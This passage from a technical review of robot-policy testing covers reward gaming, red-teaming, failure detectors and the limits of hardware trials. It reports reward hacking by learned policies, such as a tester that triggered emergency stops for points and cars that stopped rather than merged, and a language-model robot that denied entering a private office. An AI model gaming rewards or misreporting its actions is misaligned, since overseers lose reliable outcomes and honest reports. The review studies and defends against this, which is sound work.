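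These experiments show that a policy can associate a task with a camera view, but the controlled tests didn't vary the arm, so they don't show whether a policy can also associate a task with a robot. Xing and colleagues list the type of arm among the features that vary across such datasets, and a policy could presumably use it in the same way. They could not identify which clues the policies trained on the large collection used. Moving a policy to a new arm usually means moving the camera too, so a failure that looks like a problem with the body may come from the view.

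The policies learned by copying recordings, so there was no reward for them to game. Of the failures in the first section, this one is closest to goal misgeneralisation, because the robot competently does something nobody asked for. The third object plays much the same role as the randomly placed coins in that section's video-game example.

### Language models in control of a robot

General-purpose language models can also control robots, although they have not learned motor skills by reinforcement learning on a robot. Berman, Ilie and colleagues connected several of these models to different robot bodies in *Claude plays robotics* (Anthropic, 2026). Results depended heavily on the type of control. When the models directly commanded the movements of a simulated arm's hand, they completed between 0 and 5.5% of kitchen tasks. No model got a simulated G1 humanoid to stand up from the floor.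 When the models steered a quadruped through a pretrained walking policy, the best one, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 54 out of 100 on a set of navigation tasks.

On a physical Go2, Claude Opus 4.6 judged that a rubbish bin was out of the way, then walked the robot into the bin and dragged it for a couple of metres. Grok 4.1 Fast saw its target reflected in a glass door and sent the robot charging at the door until someone stopped it. Both models pursued the right goal but misjudged where things were, so these are capability failures, specifically in perception.

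*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) compares how five Claude models behave in written scenarios and when controlling a simulated robot in the same situations. The models were nearly always safe and honest in the written scenarios but much less so when controlling the robot, often because they misunderstood their surroundings. Haiku 5.5 brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 simulations. Fable 5.1 denied in 62 of 100 simulations that it had entered a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so these rates don't represent everyday use. But the denials show that a robot's own report is a poor measure of what happened.

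It also helps to record a robot's attempts separately from its successes. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* describes tests in which the company Robocurve gave physical robot arms dangerous instructions, such as putting a screwdriver in a toaster. A policy called MolmoAct2 completed only 6 of the 71 tasks it attempted. Robocurve attributes the failures to lack of skill, but a table of completed tasks alone would have made MolmoAct2 look safe.

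### What a study would have to record

None of the policies in this section clearly gamed a reward because of a change of body. That is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, since most of these studies could not have detected it. To show it, a study would need to do the following:

1. **Fill in the first section's table of reward and outcome for each attempt, not just on average.** An average can hide a group of attempts with high reward and a poor outcome.
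2. **Adjust the reward's constants to the new body.** LocoFormer's reward penalises departures from a normal body height. When Liu and colleagues put a robot on stilts, it learned to walk on them, but the original height would have counted correct walking as a fault.
3. **Choose outcomes that the reward leaves out.** Distance travelled would not have exposed Bora's twisted waist. Joint angles and video would.
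4. **Train another policy on the new body with the same reward.** If this policy also scores well and behaves badly, the reward is at fault. If it behaves well, the transferred policy more likely failed because it could not control the body.
5. **Change the body in simulation before moving to hardware.** Otherwise a failure could come from either change.

Liu and colleagues came close to the fourth step by training an expert policy for each of their ten test robots. But they compared the experts with LocoFormer only on distance, so a fault shared by both would not have shown up. The first step is the hardest on a physical robot, where calculating the reward may require external equipment such as motion-capture cameras.

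## Which methods search for hidden failures before deployment?

Comparing reward with outcome exposes a fault only if the robot meets a situation that triggers it. Designers can wait for such a situation to arise in ordinary tests or use a program to search for it. Researchers have tried most of the programs described here on a single body, usually in a single simulator. The one trial on a different body also moved from simulation to hardware. Most of the programs look for falls, collisions and unfinished tasks, so they may be of little use for detecting a robot that appears to succeed by gaming its reward.

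### Why random tests miss rare failures

If a policy fails in a fraction p of attempts, the chance that N random attempts contain no failure is (1 − p)^N, or roughly e^(−pN) when p is small. A designer who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure needs about 3/p attempts. For a policy that fails once in 1,000 attempts, that is about 3,000 attempts. Most of the hardware trials in earlier sections had between 10 and 40 attempts. Even a policy that fails once in ten attempts has a 35% chance of completing ten attempts without a failure.

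Simulated attempts are easier to run than physical ones, but random testing can still need too many of them to find a rare failure. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained policies to keep a simulated humanoid standing, using fewer than 300,000 attempts for each. The median policy then fell about once in 110,000 attempts. Testing it on 300,000 random attempts, more than were used to train it, would still have had a 7% chance of finding no falls.

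### Learning from weaker policies where to look

A program could learn which starting positions are dangerous if it had enough falls to learn from, but a good policy hardly ever falls. Uesato and colleagues got round this by using falls from earlier in training, when the policy was worse:

1. During training, record each starting position, the stage of training and whether the robot fell.
2. Train a network on these records to predict the probability of a fall, f(x), from starting position x.
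3. Draw a batch of random starting positions and run the finished policy from the one with the highest f(x). Repeat with new batches until the robot falls.

The table gives the median number of attempts needed to find one failure, over five policies for each task. In the driving task, a failure was a collision with a wall.

| Task | Random tests | Tests chosen by the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |
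| Simulated driving | 1,000 | 5 |

For the humanoid, the search took 6 minutes instead of 77 hours, though training the predictor took another 70 minutes. A simpler method, which replayed the starting positions that had caused falls in training, needed about 10,000 attempts. It found no failures in one of the humanoid policies, because that policy had learned to cope with those positions. These figures are from 2018, and simulators that run thousands of robots in parallel have since made random testing much faster, though they haven't sped up hardware trials.

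Finding one failure doesn't tell the designer how common failures are, and counting failures among deliberately difficult tests would exaggerate the rate. The remedy is to give each test a weight. Suppose that 1% of starting positions are hard, that the policy falls from 1% of those, and that it never falls from the rest. The true rate is 1 in 10,000. A tester who uses hard positions half of the time makes them 50 times too common, so each fall should count as 1/50. In 1,000 tests, 500 are hard and about 5 end in a fall, which gives an estimate of

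5 × (1/50) / 1,000 = 1/10,000.

A thousand random tests would most likely have found no falls at all.

If position x occurs naturally with probability p(x) and the tester chooses it with probability q(x), the tester weights each fall by p(x)/q(x) to estimate the natural failure rate. The variance of the estimate depends on the sum of p(x)²f(x)/q(x) over all positions, where f(x) is the probability of a fall from x. This sum is smallest when q(x) is proportional to p(x)√f(x). With this method, Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 attempts to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% reliability, compared with 510,000 for random testing.

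They also used it to choose among 50 humanoid policies saved at different stages of training. After 500,000 random tests, 36 of the 50 had never failed, so random testing could not rank those 36. The weighted method chose a policy more than three times as reliable as the one random testing chose.

The method requires a correct record of whether each attempt failed, but no further detail about the outcome. It also assumes that the finished policy fails in roughly the same situations as its weaker predecessors. Uesato and colleagues did not change the robot's body, but a designer might reuse a predictor from the old body on the new one. That could work if the new robot falls from the same positions, even if at a different rate, because the search depends on how the predictor ranks positions, not on the exact probabilities. If the new robot falls from different positions, the predictor will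 steer the tests away from those positions. Running random tests alongside the chosen ones limits the damage and takes at most twice as many tests as random testing alone.

### A tester that gamed its own reward

A designer can train a second policy to cause failures step by step, instead of predicting which starting positions are dangerous. *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (Huck, Kaiser and colleagues, 2023) applied this method, entirely in simulation, to a wheeled robot that carries parts around a car factory. The learned policy controlled a virtual worker and tried to make the robot hit the worker. The robot used a conventional controller that predicts where a worker will walk and plans around them. In most of the tests, a laser scanner also stopped the robot when something came too close.

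A collision earned the worker between 100 and 200 points, depending on how fast the worker and the robot were moving. To guide the worker towards the robot, it also received e^(−d) points for each time step in which the robot was moving without touching the worker, where d was the distance between them in metres.

The worker learned to game this reward by walking in front of the robot until the scanner triggered an emergency stop, stepping back so that the robot would restart, and repeating this until time ran out. At a distance of 1.25 m, each time step is worth e^(−1.25), or about 0.29 points. Without discounting, around 350 such steps earn as much as the mildest collision, and a collision ends the attempt.

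Ending attempts in which the worker lingered near the scanner reduced the gaming but did not eliminate it. Huck and colleagues then changed the reward so that it was given once, at the end of each attempt, and equalled the highest risk score reached. Under this reward, hours of near misses score no higher than the closest one, and any collision scores at least 100. After the change they no longer saw gaming, and average run times fell by 19% to 61%.

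The repaired tester found more collisions than random movements in 24 of 27 comparisons, and the original tester did so in 19. Neither was much better than random movements at finding different kinds of collision. Huck and colleagues sorted the collisions into nine types, by features such as direction and speed. Across nine combinations of starting position and scanner setting, the repaired tester found more types than random movements in four, the same number in four and fewer in one. Maximising reward does little to make a tester search for a second type once it has found one that gives a high reward. The reward-maximising search did reveal a real design flaw, because one of the collisions it found depended on a gap between the robot's scanner fields.

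The tester needs a definition of failure and will find only what that definition covers. The worker's trick shows that somebody could keep the robot from ever delivering its parts. A factory owner might want to know that, but Huck and colleagues treated it only as a nuisance in testing. They also tested only one robot, and a worker trained to exploit the gaps in its scanner would probably need retraining for a robot with different sensors.

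### Changing the objects and the scene

*Red-teaming* is a deliberate search for conditions in which a system fails. In recent work on robot arms, researchers search by changing the objects, the scene or the instruction. SPOTA, described in an earlier section, instead draws its simulator versions at random.

*Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) searches for small changes to an object's shape that make the policy fail. It deforms the object by moving selected points on its surface. The experiments covered grasping, precise insertion and drawer opening. The grasping tests used 22 everyday objects, with 64 attempts per object. The policy could pick up each object at least a quarter of the time in its normal shape. The search caused significant failures in all three tasks, even when it could make only limited changes. In drawer opening, deforming the object at hand-picked points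 made the policy fail almost every time.

This evidence concerns new objects rather than new robots, but the two are related because a grasp depends on how the hand and the object fit together. A mug that is slightly too wide for one gripper presents much the same problem as an ordinary mug for a slightly narrower gripper. A policy that fails when an object changes by a few millimetres is therefore probably a poor candidate for transfer to a new hand.

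*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) keeps the instruction fixed and changes features of the scene, such as the positions of the objects and the camera. If θ is the list of these settings, the search looks for scenes with a high failure rate,

P_fail(θ) = average of (1 − success) over attempts in scene θ,

where success is 1 or 0. The search also has to produce a varied collection. A *quality-diversity* search typically divides the possible scenes into cells, for instance by camera height and object position, and keeps the hardest scene it finds in each. This addresses the weakness of Huck and colleagues' tester, because fifty versions of one bad camera angle would fill only one cell. The method leaves out the most extreme scenes and uses successful attempts from the remaining ones to train the policy further.

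Xing and colleagues showed that a policy can choose its task by the camera view. A new arm usually comes with a new view, so camera position matters for transfer. A designer could run this search on the old arm before moving the policy. θ could also include properties of the robot, such as link length or gripper width, although the paper describes only changes to the scene. Because the instruction stays fixed, the search could miss a policy that ignores its instructions but happens to do the right task.

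The search also depends entirely on how success is defined. Suppose a robot in scene A opens the correct drawer in 80% of attempts, but in half of those attempts it also pulls out the drawer above. In scene B, it opens the correct drawer in 60% of attempts and touches nothing else. If success means only that the correct drawer is open, the failure rates are 20% and 40%, and the search selects scene B. If pulling out the other drawer counts as failure, the rates are 60% and 40%, and the search selects scene A.

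To find gaming, a designer could make the search look for scenes where the training reward is high but a separate outcome measure is poor, instead of scenes where the policy fails. *CRITICHACK* checks reward models for a similar mismatch, but only in ordinary attempts.

### Gaming that appears as policies improve

Tests on weaker policies can miss gaming that begins only when a policy becomes good enough to find the loophole. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) found that this can happen, using simulations of traffic, an epidemic, blood sugar control and a video game, but no robots. In four of the five cases where a flawed reward led to gaming, the true reward fell abruptly as network size increased.

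In one case, neural networks controlled cars joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys, but the reward measured average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones learned to stop on the slip road and never merge. For illustration, suppose that if one car merges, all 20 cars travel at 28 m/s, so the average is 28 m/s. If that car stops and the other 19 travel at 30 m/s, the average rises to 28.5 m/s, even though the stopped car never reaches its destination. Testing only the small networks would not have revealed this failure.

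Pan and colleagues also varied how precisely the network could control a car's acceleration, which is the closest their experiments come to a change of body. With finer control, the flawed reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. In the epidemic simulation, giving the network better information about infections had a similar but smaller effect. A robot with more precise motors or better sensors might start to game a reward that a cruder robot did not game. This is a reason to search for gaming again after an upgrade, even if the reward and task are unchanged.

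Checking beforehand that the flawed reward agreed with the true one would have given little protection, because in most of the cases the two were still strongly correlated in ordinary attempts.

### Comparing a policy with one that people trust

Pan and colleagues then tried to detect problematic policies without using the true reward. They compared each policy with a *trusted policy*, one that people have checked and found acceptable, though it may not be the best available. The trusted policy in these experiments was a small or medium-sized network.

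The computer runs the suspect policy and, at regular intervals, calculates what each policy would do in the current situation. If P and Q are the two policies' probabilities for each action, and M is the average of P and Q, one measure of their difference is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*,

JSD = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M).

The distance between the two policies is zero when they agree and about 0.69 when they have no action in common. If the suspect policy would brake with probability 0.9 and the trusted one with probability 0.1, the distance is 0.37. The computer then summarises the distances over the whole attempt, such as by their average or range.

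The table shows how often a detector gave a larger distance to a problematic policy than to an acceptable one. Guessing would score 50%. The last column uses the Hellinger distance, another measure of the difference between P and Q.

| Task and flaw in the reward | Policies (problematic) | Average JSD | Range of Hellinger distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 76.2% |
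| Merging, speed measured only near the junction | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, speed instead of journey time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 88.1% |

Neither detector worked on every task. The average did worse than guessing on the epidemic task, where the range did best. A designer facing a new task would need labelled examples of the gaming in question to know which detector to use. The tests also used few policies. Seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones make 21 pairs, so a score of 81.0% means the detector ranked 17 pairs correctly.

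A more basic difficulty is that a policy can differ from the trusted one because it is better. The designer can at most use the method to decide which policies to look at first. That would be enough for some faults. Bora's humanoid held its waist at the limit throughout every attempt, and a trusted policy that kept the waist straight would have differed from it at every step.

Comparing two policies is harder when they control different bodies. Pan and colleagues gave both policies the same observations and compared their actions, which is impossible if the new robot has a different number of joints. Even when the numbers match, a good policy for a heavier robot should command different movements, so the distance between the two policies' actions would be large whether the new policy was good or bad. Comparing the movement of the hand or the body instead of the joint commands would help if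 the new robot should move in the same way, but it would wrongly flag a robot that has found a legitimate new strategy, such as the disabled ant that turned round and crawled.

### Detectors and stress tests for gaming

In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) built six detectors and used a weighted vote among them to flag attempts at a task that involved gaming. They tested the detectors on 15 simulated tasks, including four with simulated robots. Three experts labelled 2,156 attempts and judged that 21.3% involved gaming. The detectors found 81.7% of the gamed attempts, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct.

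The two figures can be combined to estimate a false-alarm rate, which the second figure does not measure. If they hold for the whole labelled set, the detectors caught 375 of about 459 gamed attempts and wrongly flagged about 103 of the other 1,697 (6%). If gaming were less common, a larger share of the alarms would be false. If only 1% of attempts were gamed and the detectors performed equally well, just 12% of their alarms would be correct.

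The two detectors that contributed most both compare the training reward with a separate measure of the true objective. A designer who has that measure can fill in the first section's table of reward and outcome directly. On hardware the measure is often missing, which leaves only the other detectors, which detect signs such as sudden jumps in reward or unusual sequences of actions. The definition of gaming was rather broad, because the true objective for the simulated robots was energy efficiency, and a robot that runs fast but wastes energy might therefore count as gaming a reward for speed.

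The January 2026 revision of the paper is titled *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*. An *evaluator stress test* makes a controlled change that should not affect a fair score, then checks whether the score changes. The revision reports figures of 78.4% and 81.7% for reinforcement learning, but the earlier version had reported the same figures for the six detectors, without a stress test. The figures are therefore weak evidence that stress tests work.

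Stress testing is a sound idea, and some of the experiments in earlier sections amount to stress tests. In one, Kadian and colleagues tested policies with sliding along walls switched off. Scores fell most for policies trained with sliding, but they also fell for the others, so a drop does not prove that a policy was exploiting the sliding error. The designer needs a comparison policy to know how large a drop to expect.

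Changing the robot's body can't serve as the stress test, because a fair score may well change too. The designer would have to test each body separately, using changes that shouldn't affect a fair score on that body. The test also finds a loophole only if someone has thought to include a change that disrupts it.

### Alarms that watch a running policy

Any search will miss some failures, so designers often begin with supervised trials in which a person can stop the robot. A *failure detector* monitors the policy and alerts that person early.

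*SAFE* (2025) introduces a failure detector, also called SAFE, for vision-language-action models. It uses the activity in the last layer of the policy's network, where patterns during failures look similar across tasks. In one version, a small network turns the activity at each step into a number between 0 and 1, and the failure score is the running total. The training data are attempts labelled as successes or failures, without labels for when the failure began.

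In simulated tests on tasks absent from its training, SAFE scored failed attempts higher than successful ones 78% of the time, compared with 74% for the best of the other methods. This measure is the AUC, called AUROC in the section on reward models. The tests included two different robots, but the researchers trained a separate detector for each, so the results don't show whether a detector trained on one robot would work on the other.

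Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, use only the policy's commands. Many robot policies plan a short sequence of actions, carry out the first part and then plan again, so that consecutive plans overlap. ActProbe calculates two numbers from them:

- **Inconsistency**, the mean squared difference between the old and new plans for the same moments. It is high when the policy keeps changing its mind.
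- **Size**, the square root of the sum of the squared commands in the current plan. Unusually large commands are often attempts to correct a mistake.

A small network with a memory estimates the probability of failure from these numbers, the elapsed time and the task description. After the first quarter of an attempt, its AUC on new tasks averaged 74%, compared with 65% for the version of SAFE that did best overall.

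Huang and colleagues trained the failure detector ActProbe on one policy, GR00T, and tested it without further training on another, π₀.₅. Its AUC ranged from 58% to 70% across six kinds of task. At 58%, the detector ranks a failure above a success only slightly more often than the 50% expected by chance. Both policies ran in the same kitchen simulator, so the test did not involve a change of body.

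They also tested a change of body by taking the detector they had trained on GR00T with a simulated Franka arm and using it with GR00T on a physical Unitree G1-D humanoid. A trial counted as correct if the detector raised an alarm during a failure or stayed silent during a success.

| Task on the humanoid | ActProbe | SAFE | STAC-Single |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a yellow pear | 6 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
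| Pick up a milk carton | 5 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 |

ActProbe was the best of the three, with 11 correct trials out of 24. Huang and colleagues count this as successful transfer, but it is a poor result. Every trial either failed or succeeded, so one of two fixed rules, always sounding the alarm or never sounding it, must have been correct in at least 12 trials.

STAC-Single, which also measures disagreement between overlapping plans, was wrong in 23 of 24 trials. The simplest explanation is that nearly all the trials ended the same way and STAC-Single produced the same wrong output almost every time. That could happen if its threshold was far too high or too low for the new robot.

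Detectors like these are also poorly suited to finding specification gaming. ActProbe detects hesitation and oversized corrections, which are signs that a policy is struggling, but a robot that has learned to open the wrong drawer may do so smoothly. SAFE could in principle learn to recognise such behaviour, but only if someone had labelled examples of it as failures.

Huang and colleagues also used ActProbe during training, to cut short attempts that seemed likely to fail. The policy reached the same success rate with 2.9 times fewer interactions with the simulator. However, an attempt that the detector cuts short can't earn the reward for success, so training may favour actions that the detector doesn't flag. Pan and colleagues warn that a policy trained against a detector will exploit the detector's weaknesses. A designer who uses a detector in this way should not rely on it in later trials.

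### Why a threshold may fail on a new body

A detector produces a score, and someone has to decide how high the score must be before the alarm sounds. SAFE and ActProbe both use *conformal calibration*, which sets the threshold from past successes. In ActProbe's version, the designer chooses an acceptable rate of false alarms, α, and collects n successful attempts that the detector did not train on. The computer records the highest score in each attempt and sorts these scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position

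k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 99 successful attempts and α = 0.15, k is 85. Now add one new successful attempt. If it comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It sets off the alarm only if it lands in one of the top 15, so the false-alarm rate is at most 15%. The argument makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution or the quality of the detector. (SAFE's threshold varies over the course of an attempt, but its guarantee has the same basis.)

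The guarantee covers only successful attempts, so a detector that gives random scores satisfies it while missing about 85% of failures. The guarantee also requires the old and new attempts to be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them would not change the probabilities. Attempts on two different robots usually aren't exchangeable. For example, a robot with twice as many joints, each receiving commands of the same typical size, has a "size" score √2 times larger even when nothing is wrong.

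Suppose that on the old robot, the scores of successful attempts follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and failures have scores around 0.60 with the same spread. For α = 0.15, the threshold is about 0.40. The next table shows what happens if a new body shifts every score by 0.20.

| | Successes that set off the alarm | Failures that set off the alarm |
|---|---|---|
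| Old robot | 15% | 98% |
| New robot, scores 0.20 higher | 83% | nearly 100% |
| New robot, scores 0.20 lower | 0.1% | 49% |

The scores separate successes from failures equally well in all three rows, with the same AUC. Only the threshold is wrong. If the scores rise, the operator will probably notice the constant alarms and recalibrate. If they fall, the alarm is quiet and seems to work well, but it misses half of the failures.

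SAFE's guaranteed false-alarm rate doesn't strictly apply to new tasks either, because SAFE sets its threshold on familiar ones.

Recalibrating on the new robot restores the guarantee, and the minimum amount of data is small. Position k cannot exceed n, the number of successful attempts, so n must be at least (1 − α)/α. The minimum is 6 attempts for α = 0.15, 19 for α = 0.05 and 99 for α = 0.01. However, the guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets, and with only 6 attempts the actual false-alarm rate can be well above or below the target.

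Someone also has to decide which of those calibration attempts succeeded. If they check only whether the drawer is open and overlook another drawer the robot pulled out, some of the attempts will be examples of gaming, and their scores will count as normal when the threshold is set.

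## When can a test result be trusted, and does it still hold for a new body?

A test can mislead even if the policy exploits nothing. Bora found several faults of this kind while training the simulated humanoid described earlier. Like Bora's other results, they show what can go wrong but not how often. The evidence on hardware trials comes from comparing simulation with reality, and the evidence on new bodies comes largely from simulated arms.

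### A pass mark that was impossible to fail

Bora's training program kept promoting the humanoid's policy to larger leg lifts, although both of the robot's feet stayed on the ground. The program promoted the policy if the difference between actual and reference joint angles, averaged over ten joints and the whole motion, was below 0.25 radians. The lifting hip missed its target by 1.03 radians (59 degrees), but the average was only 0.06 to 0.07 radians.

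Suppose that one joint out of J misses by e during a fraction ρ of the motion, and that no other error exceeds ε. The average error is then at most

ρe/J + ε.

With J = 10 and ρ = 0.3, a miss of 1.03 radians adds only 0.03 to the average. If ε is 0.04, the hip would fail the test only if it missed by more than (0.25 − 0.04) × 10/0.3 = 7 radians, which is over a full turn.

*RACE* (2026), which ranks saved versions of a policy, gives a similar example. One policy made a single large error but had a lower mean squared error than the other, because the rest of its errors were small.

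The program never refused to promote the policy, which was a warning sign. It made seven promotions, at intervals of 41 to 44 training rounds, about as often as its rate limit of one every 42 or so rounds allowed. Bora recommends counting refusals and distrusting a pass mark that produces none. A policy that was good throughout would also produce no refusals, so it makes sense to try the test on a policy known to lack the skill, such as one that stands still.

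Bora's corrected pass mark uses the largest error among the joints that the motion moves. It also requires the lifted foot to reach a minimum height and to press on the ground with less than 1 newton for part of the swing. A pass mark can also be too strict. One version required the foot to be in the air for 50% of the swing, but playing back the half-size reference motion kept the foot in the air for only about 30%. Playing back the reference before training shows what at least one policy can achieve.

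Scores from different stages of training may not be comparable either. When Bora resumed training from a saved policy, the top commanded speed dropped from 1.7 to 1.0 m/s and the terrain became easier, because the saved file contained the network but not the difficulty level. A lower fall rate after that could be due only to the easier terrain.

### Credit for random noise

During training, the program adds random noise to the policy's commands so that the robot tries new movements. In Bora's training statistics, the foot reached 61% to 69% of its target height, but with the noise switched off, the robot did not lift the foot at all.

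The noise on the ankle commands was about 40 degrees, enough to tip the foot onto its toe. This raised the foot's centre of mass, whose height the program measured. The foot was still carrying about 360 newtons, roughly half the robot's weight, so the robot was standing on both feet.

More training data would only have given a more precise measurement of the noise's effect. Bora's remedy is to test without noise and to count height only while the foot presses on the ground with less than 1 newton of force. The general rule is to test a policy as it will run on the real robot, so if it acts randomly there, it should also act randomly in the test.

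### Pushing every robot at the same point in its stride

Bora also tested how well the walking robot coped with pushes. The program started many simulated robots together, waited a fixed time and pushed them all at once. From one side, a push of 0.5 m/s knocked over 88% of the robots, while a push of 2.0 m/s knocked over only 50%.

Whether a push knocks a robot over depends on where the robot is in its stride. The robots had all started together, so they were all at the same point when the push came. The test therefore measured the danger of a push at that point, not the average danger over a stride.

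Testing more robots doesn't correct the error that arises when pushes always arrive in the same part of the stride. In an invented example, a push during the first quarter of the stride makes the robot fall 80% of the time, and a push at any other moment does so 10% of the time. The true fall rate, averaged over the whole stride, is 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 10% = 27.5%. If the push always arrives in the first quarter, a test with 32 robots will give a rate of about 80%, with a standard error of 7 points. Using 3,200 robots reduces the standard error to 0.7 points, but the result will still be about 80%, which is more than 50 points too high.

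The solution is to push each robot at its own random time within a window. In the example, a window of 0.8 seconds, or one stride, covers every point in the stride equally and gives 27.5% on average. A window of 1 second covers the first quarter of the stride twice, so 40% of the pushes land there and the average result is 38%. The window should therefore last a whole number of strides, or be so much longer than one stride that a leftover partial stride has little effect.

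Bora used a window of 1 second, which was longer than the robot's stride. The results then made sense:

| Push | Robots that fell while walking | Robots that fell while standing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 3% | 10% |
| 1.0 m/s | 27% | 38% |
| 1.5 m/s | 35% | 44% |
| 2.0 m/s | 47% | 62% |

A large difference between pushes from the left and from the right also disappeared. This matters when comparing two bodies, because different robots usually have different strides. In the synchronised test, the push will probably reach each robot at a different point in its stride, and one may look more stable for that reason alone.

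In a separate mistake, the program's summary reported the largest push that the robot survived in at least one direction, but Bora wanted the largest push that it could survive in every direction. The summary showed no problem, although 38% of the robots fell when pushed from another direction.

### What a run of successful hardware trials shows

The previous section used (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that a policy with failure rate p completes n attempts without a failure, to find how many attempts a tester needs. Setting it to 5% and solving for p instead gives the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, called the 95% upper bound:

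p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Since 0.05 is about e⁻³, the bound is roughly 3/n. For 120 trials it is 1 − 0.05^(1/120) = 0.0247, or about 2.5%.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 120 | 2.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

After 120 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 2.5%. At that rate, a robot that opens 200 drawers a day would fail about five times a day, so 120 clean trials may not be enough. One failure in the 120 trials would raise the bound to about 3.9%.

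Most studies run fewer trials than that. Tests of robot arms often have only 10 to 60 trials, according to *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), a paper on comparing robot policies. Even the quadrupeds that completed all 20 of their outdoor runs on four legs with PolyMorph could have a true failure rate of almost 14%.

The bound assumes that the trials are independent and come from the same conditions as deployment, in the same proportions. Suppose one in ten of the owner's drawers has a glass handle, the policy always fails on glass, and the laboratory has no glass handles. The policy could pass all 120 trials and still fail 10% of the time in use.

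Repeating the same few situations causes a similar problem. If the 120 trials consist of 20 repeats in each of six kitchens, and the kitchen alone determines whether the robot succeeds, the tester has only six independent results. The bound is then 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or 39%. The bound also covers only what the tester counts as a failure.

### Adding simulated trials to real ones

Simulated trials are cheap but biased, and real ones are accurate but expensive. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combine them in a method called SureSim. It runs the policy in n situations both on the robot and in simulation, and in N more situations in simulation only. In its simplest form, the estimate of the policy's average real score is

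(average simulated score in the N extra situations) + (average of real score minus simulated score in the n pairs).

Suppose the policy averages 0.75 in the extra simulations. In the paired trials it averages 0.70 on the robot and 0.80 in simulation, so the simulated scores are 0.10 too high. The estimate of its average score on the robot is therefore 0.75 − 0.10 = 0.65. A policy that exploits an error in the simulator would score too high in simulation, but the correction would remove the excess as long as the exploit also occurs in the paired trials.

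How much the simulations help depends on how well they predict individual real scores. If N is very large, the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the n differences. With standard deviations σᵣ for the real scores and σₛ for the simulated ones, and a correlation of ρ between them, the variance of a difference is

σᵣ² + σₛ² − 2ρσᵣσₛ.

If the real and simulated scores have the same standard deviation σ and a correlation of ρ, the variance of their difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ). Using the real scores alone gives a variance of σ², so the simulations help only if ρ is above 0.5. A simulator that gets the average exactly right but doesn't predict which situations are hard would make the estimate worse.

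Badithela and colleagues tested this on two policies, using a Franka arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. The first policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and they tested how well it handled the other objects. The second was π₀, fine-tuned on seven objects.

| Policy | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Saving in hardware trials |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.72 | over 25% |
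| π₀, four starting positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| π₀, three starting positions | −0.05 | none |

The tomato policy's evaluation combined five attempts on each of 60 real objects with tests on 700 additional simulated objects. Adding the simulated tests narrowed the 90% confidence interval for the average score from a width of 0.187 to 0.16. Because the width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of objects, reaching 0.16 with hardware alone would have required about 60 × (0.187/0.16)² ≈ 82 objects.

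The last two rows use the same policy and simulator, and differ only in that one leaves out a difficult starting position. The simulator apparently predicted that this position was harder than the others, but it could not predict which objects would cause trouble in the easier positions. A designer therefore can't assume that a saving reported for one set of tests will apply to another.

The method's guarantee requires all the situations, including the extra simulated ones, to come from the same distribution as deployment. The experiments only approximate this, because the extra objects came from a separate online library. The researchers removed object types with no counterpart among the real objects, but the remaining simulated objects may still be easier or harder than the real ones. The method also estimates an average score, so it does little to rule out a rare but serious failure.

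*Beyond Binary Success* (2026), a different paper with the same main title, uses the same estimator with simulated scenes reconstructed by 3D Gaussian splatting. Another method, *control variates*, uses the correlation to adjust the estimate. It sometimes gave narrower intervals in Badithela and colleagues' simulated tests, but the intervals could miss the true average more often than they should. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) instead chooses which real trials to run within a budget of 100, varying the camera view, table height and object position.

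*RACE* checks a policy's predictions against recordings of successful attempts, so it needs no new trials. This helps in choosing which version to test first, but recordings of successful attempts contain little evidence about what a policy does once something has gone wrong.

### World models as test environments

A world model can also stand in for the robot during testing. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) by fine-tuning the video generator Veo 2 on recordings of a two-armed robot, ALOHA 2. The policy chooses its next movements based on generated images of four camera views, and Veo then generates the images that should follow.

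Researchers compared eight versions of a policy in 80 combinations of scene and instruction, both in Veo and on the robot. People judged whether each eight-second attempt succeeded. Veo ranked the versions accurately, but its predicted success rates were too low. The older world models mentioned earlier erred in the other direction, showing failed grasps as completed ones. Because the direction of the bias differs between models, a designer can't correct for it without some real trials.

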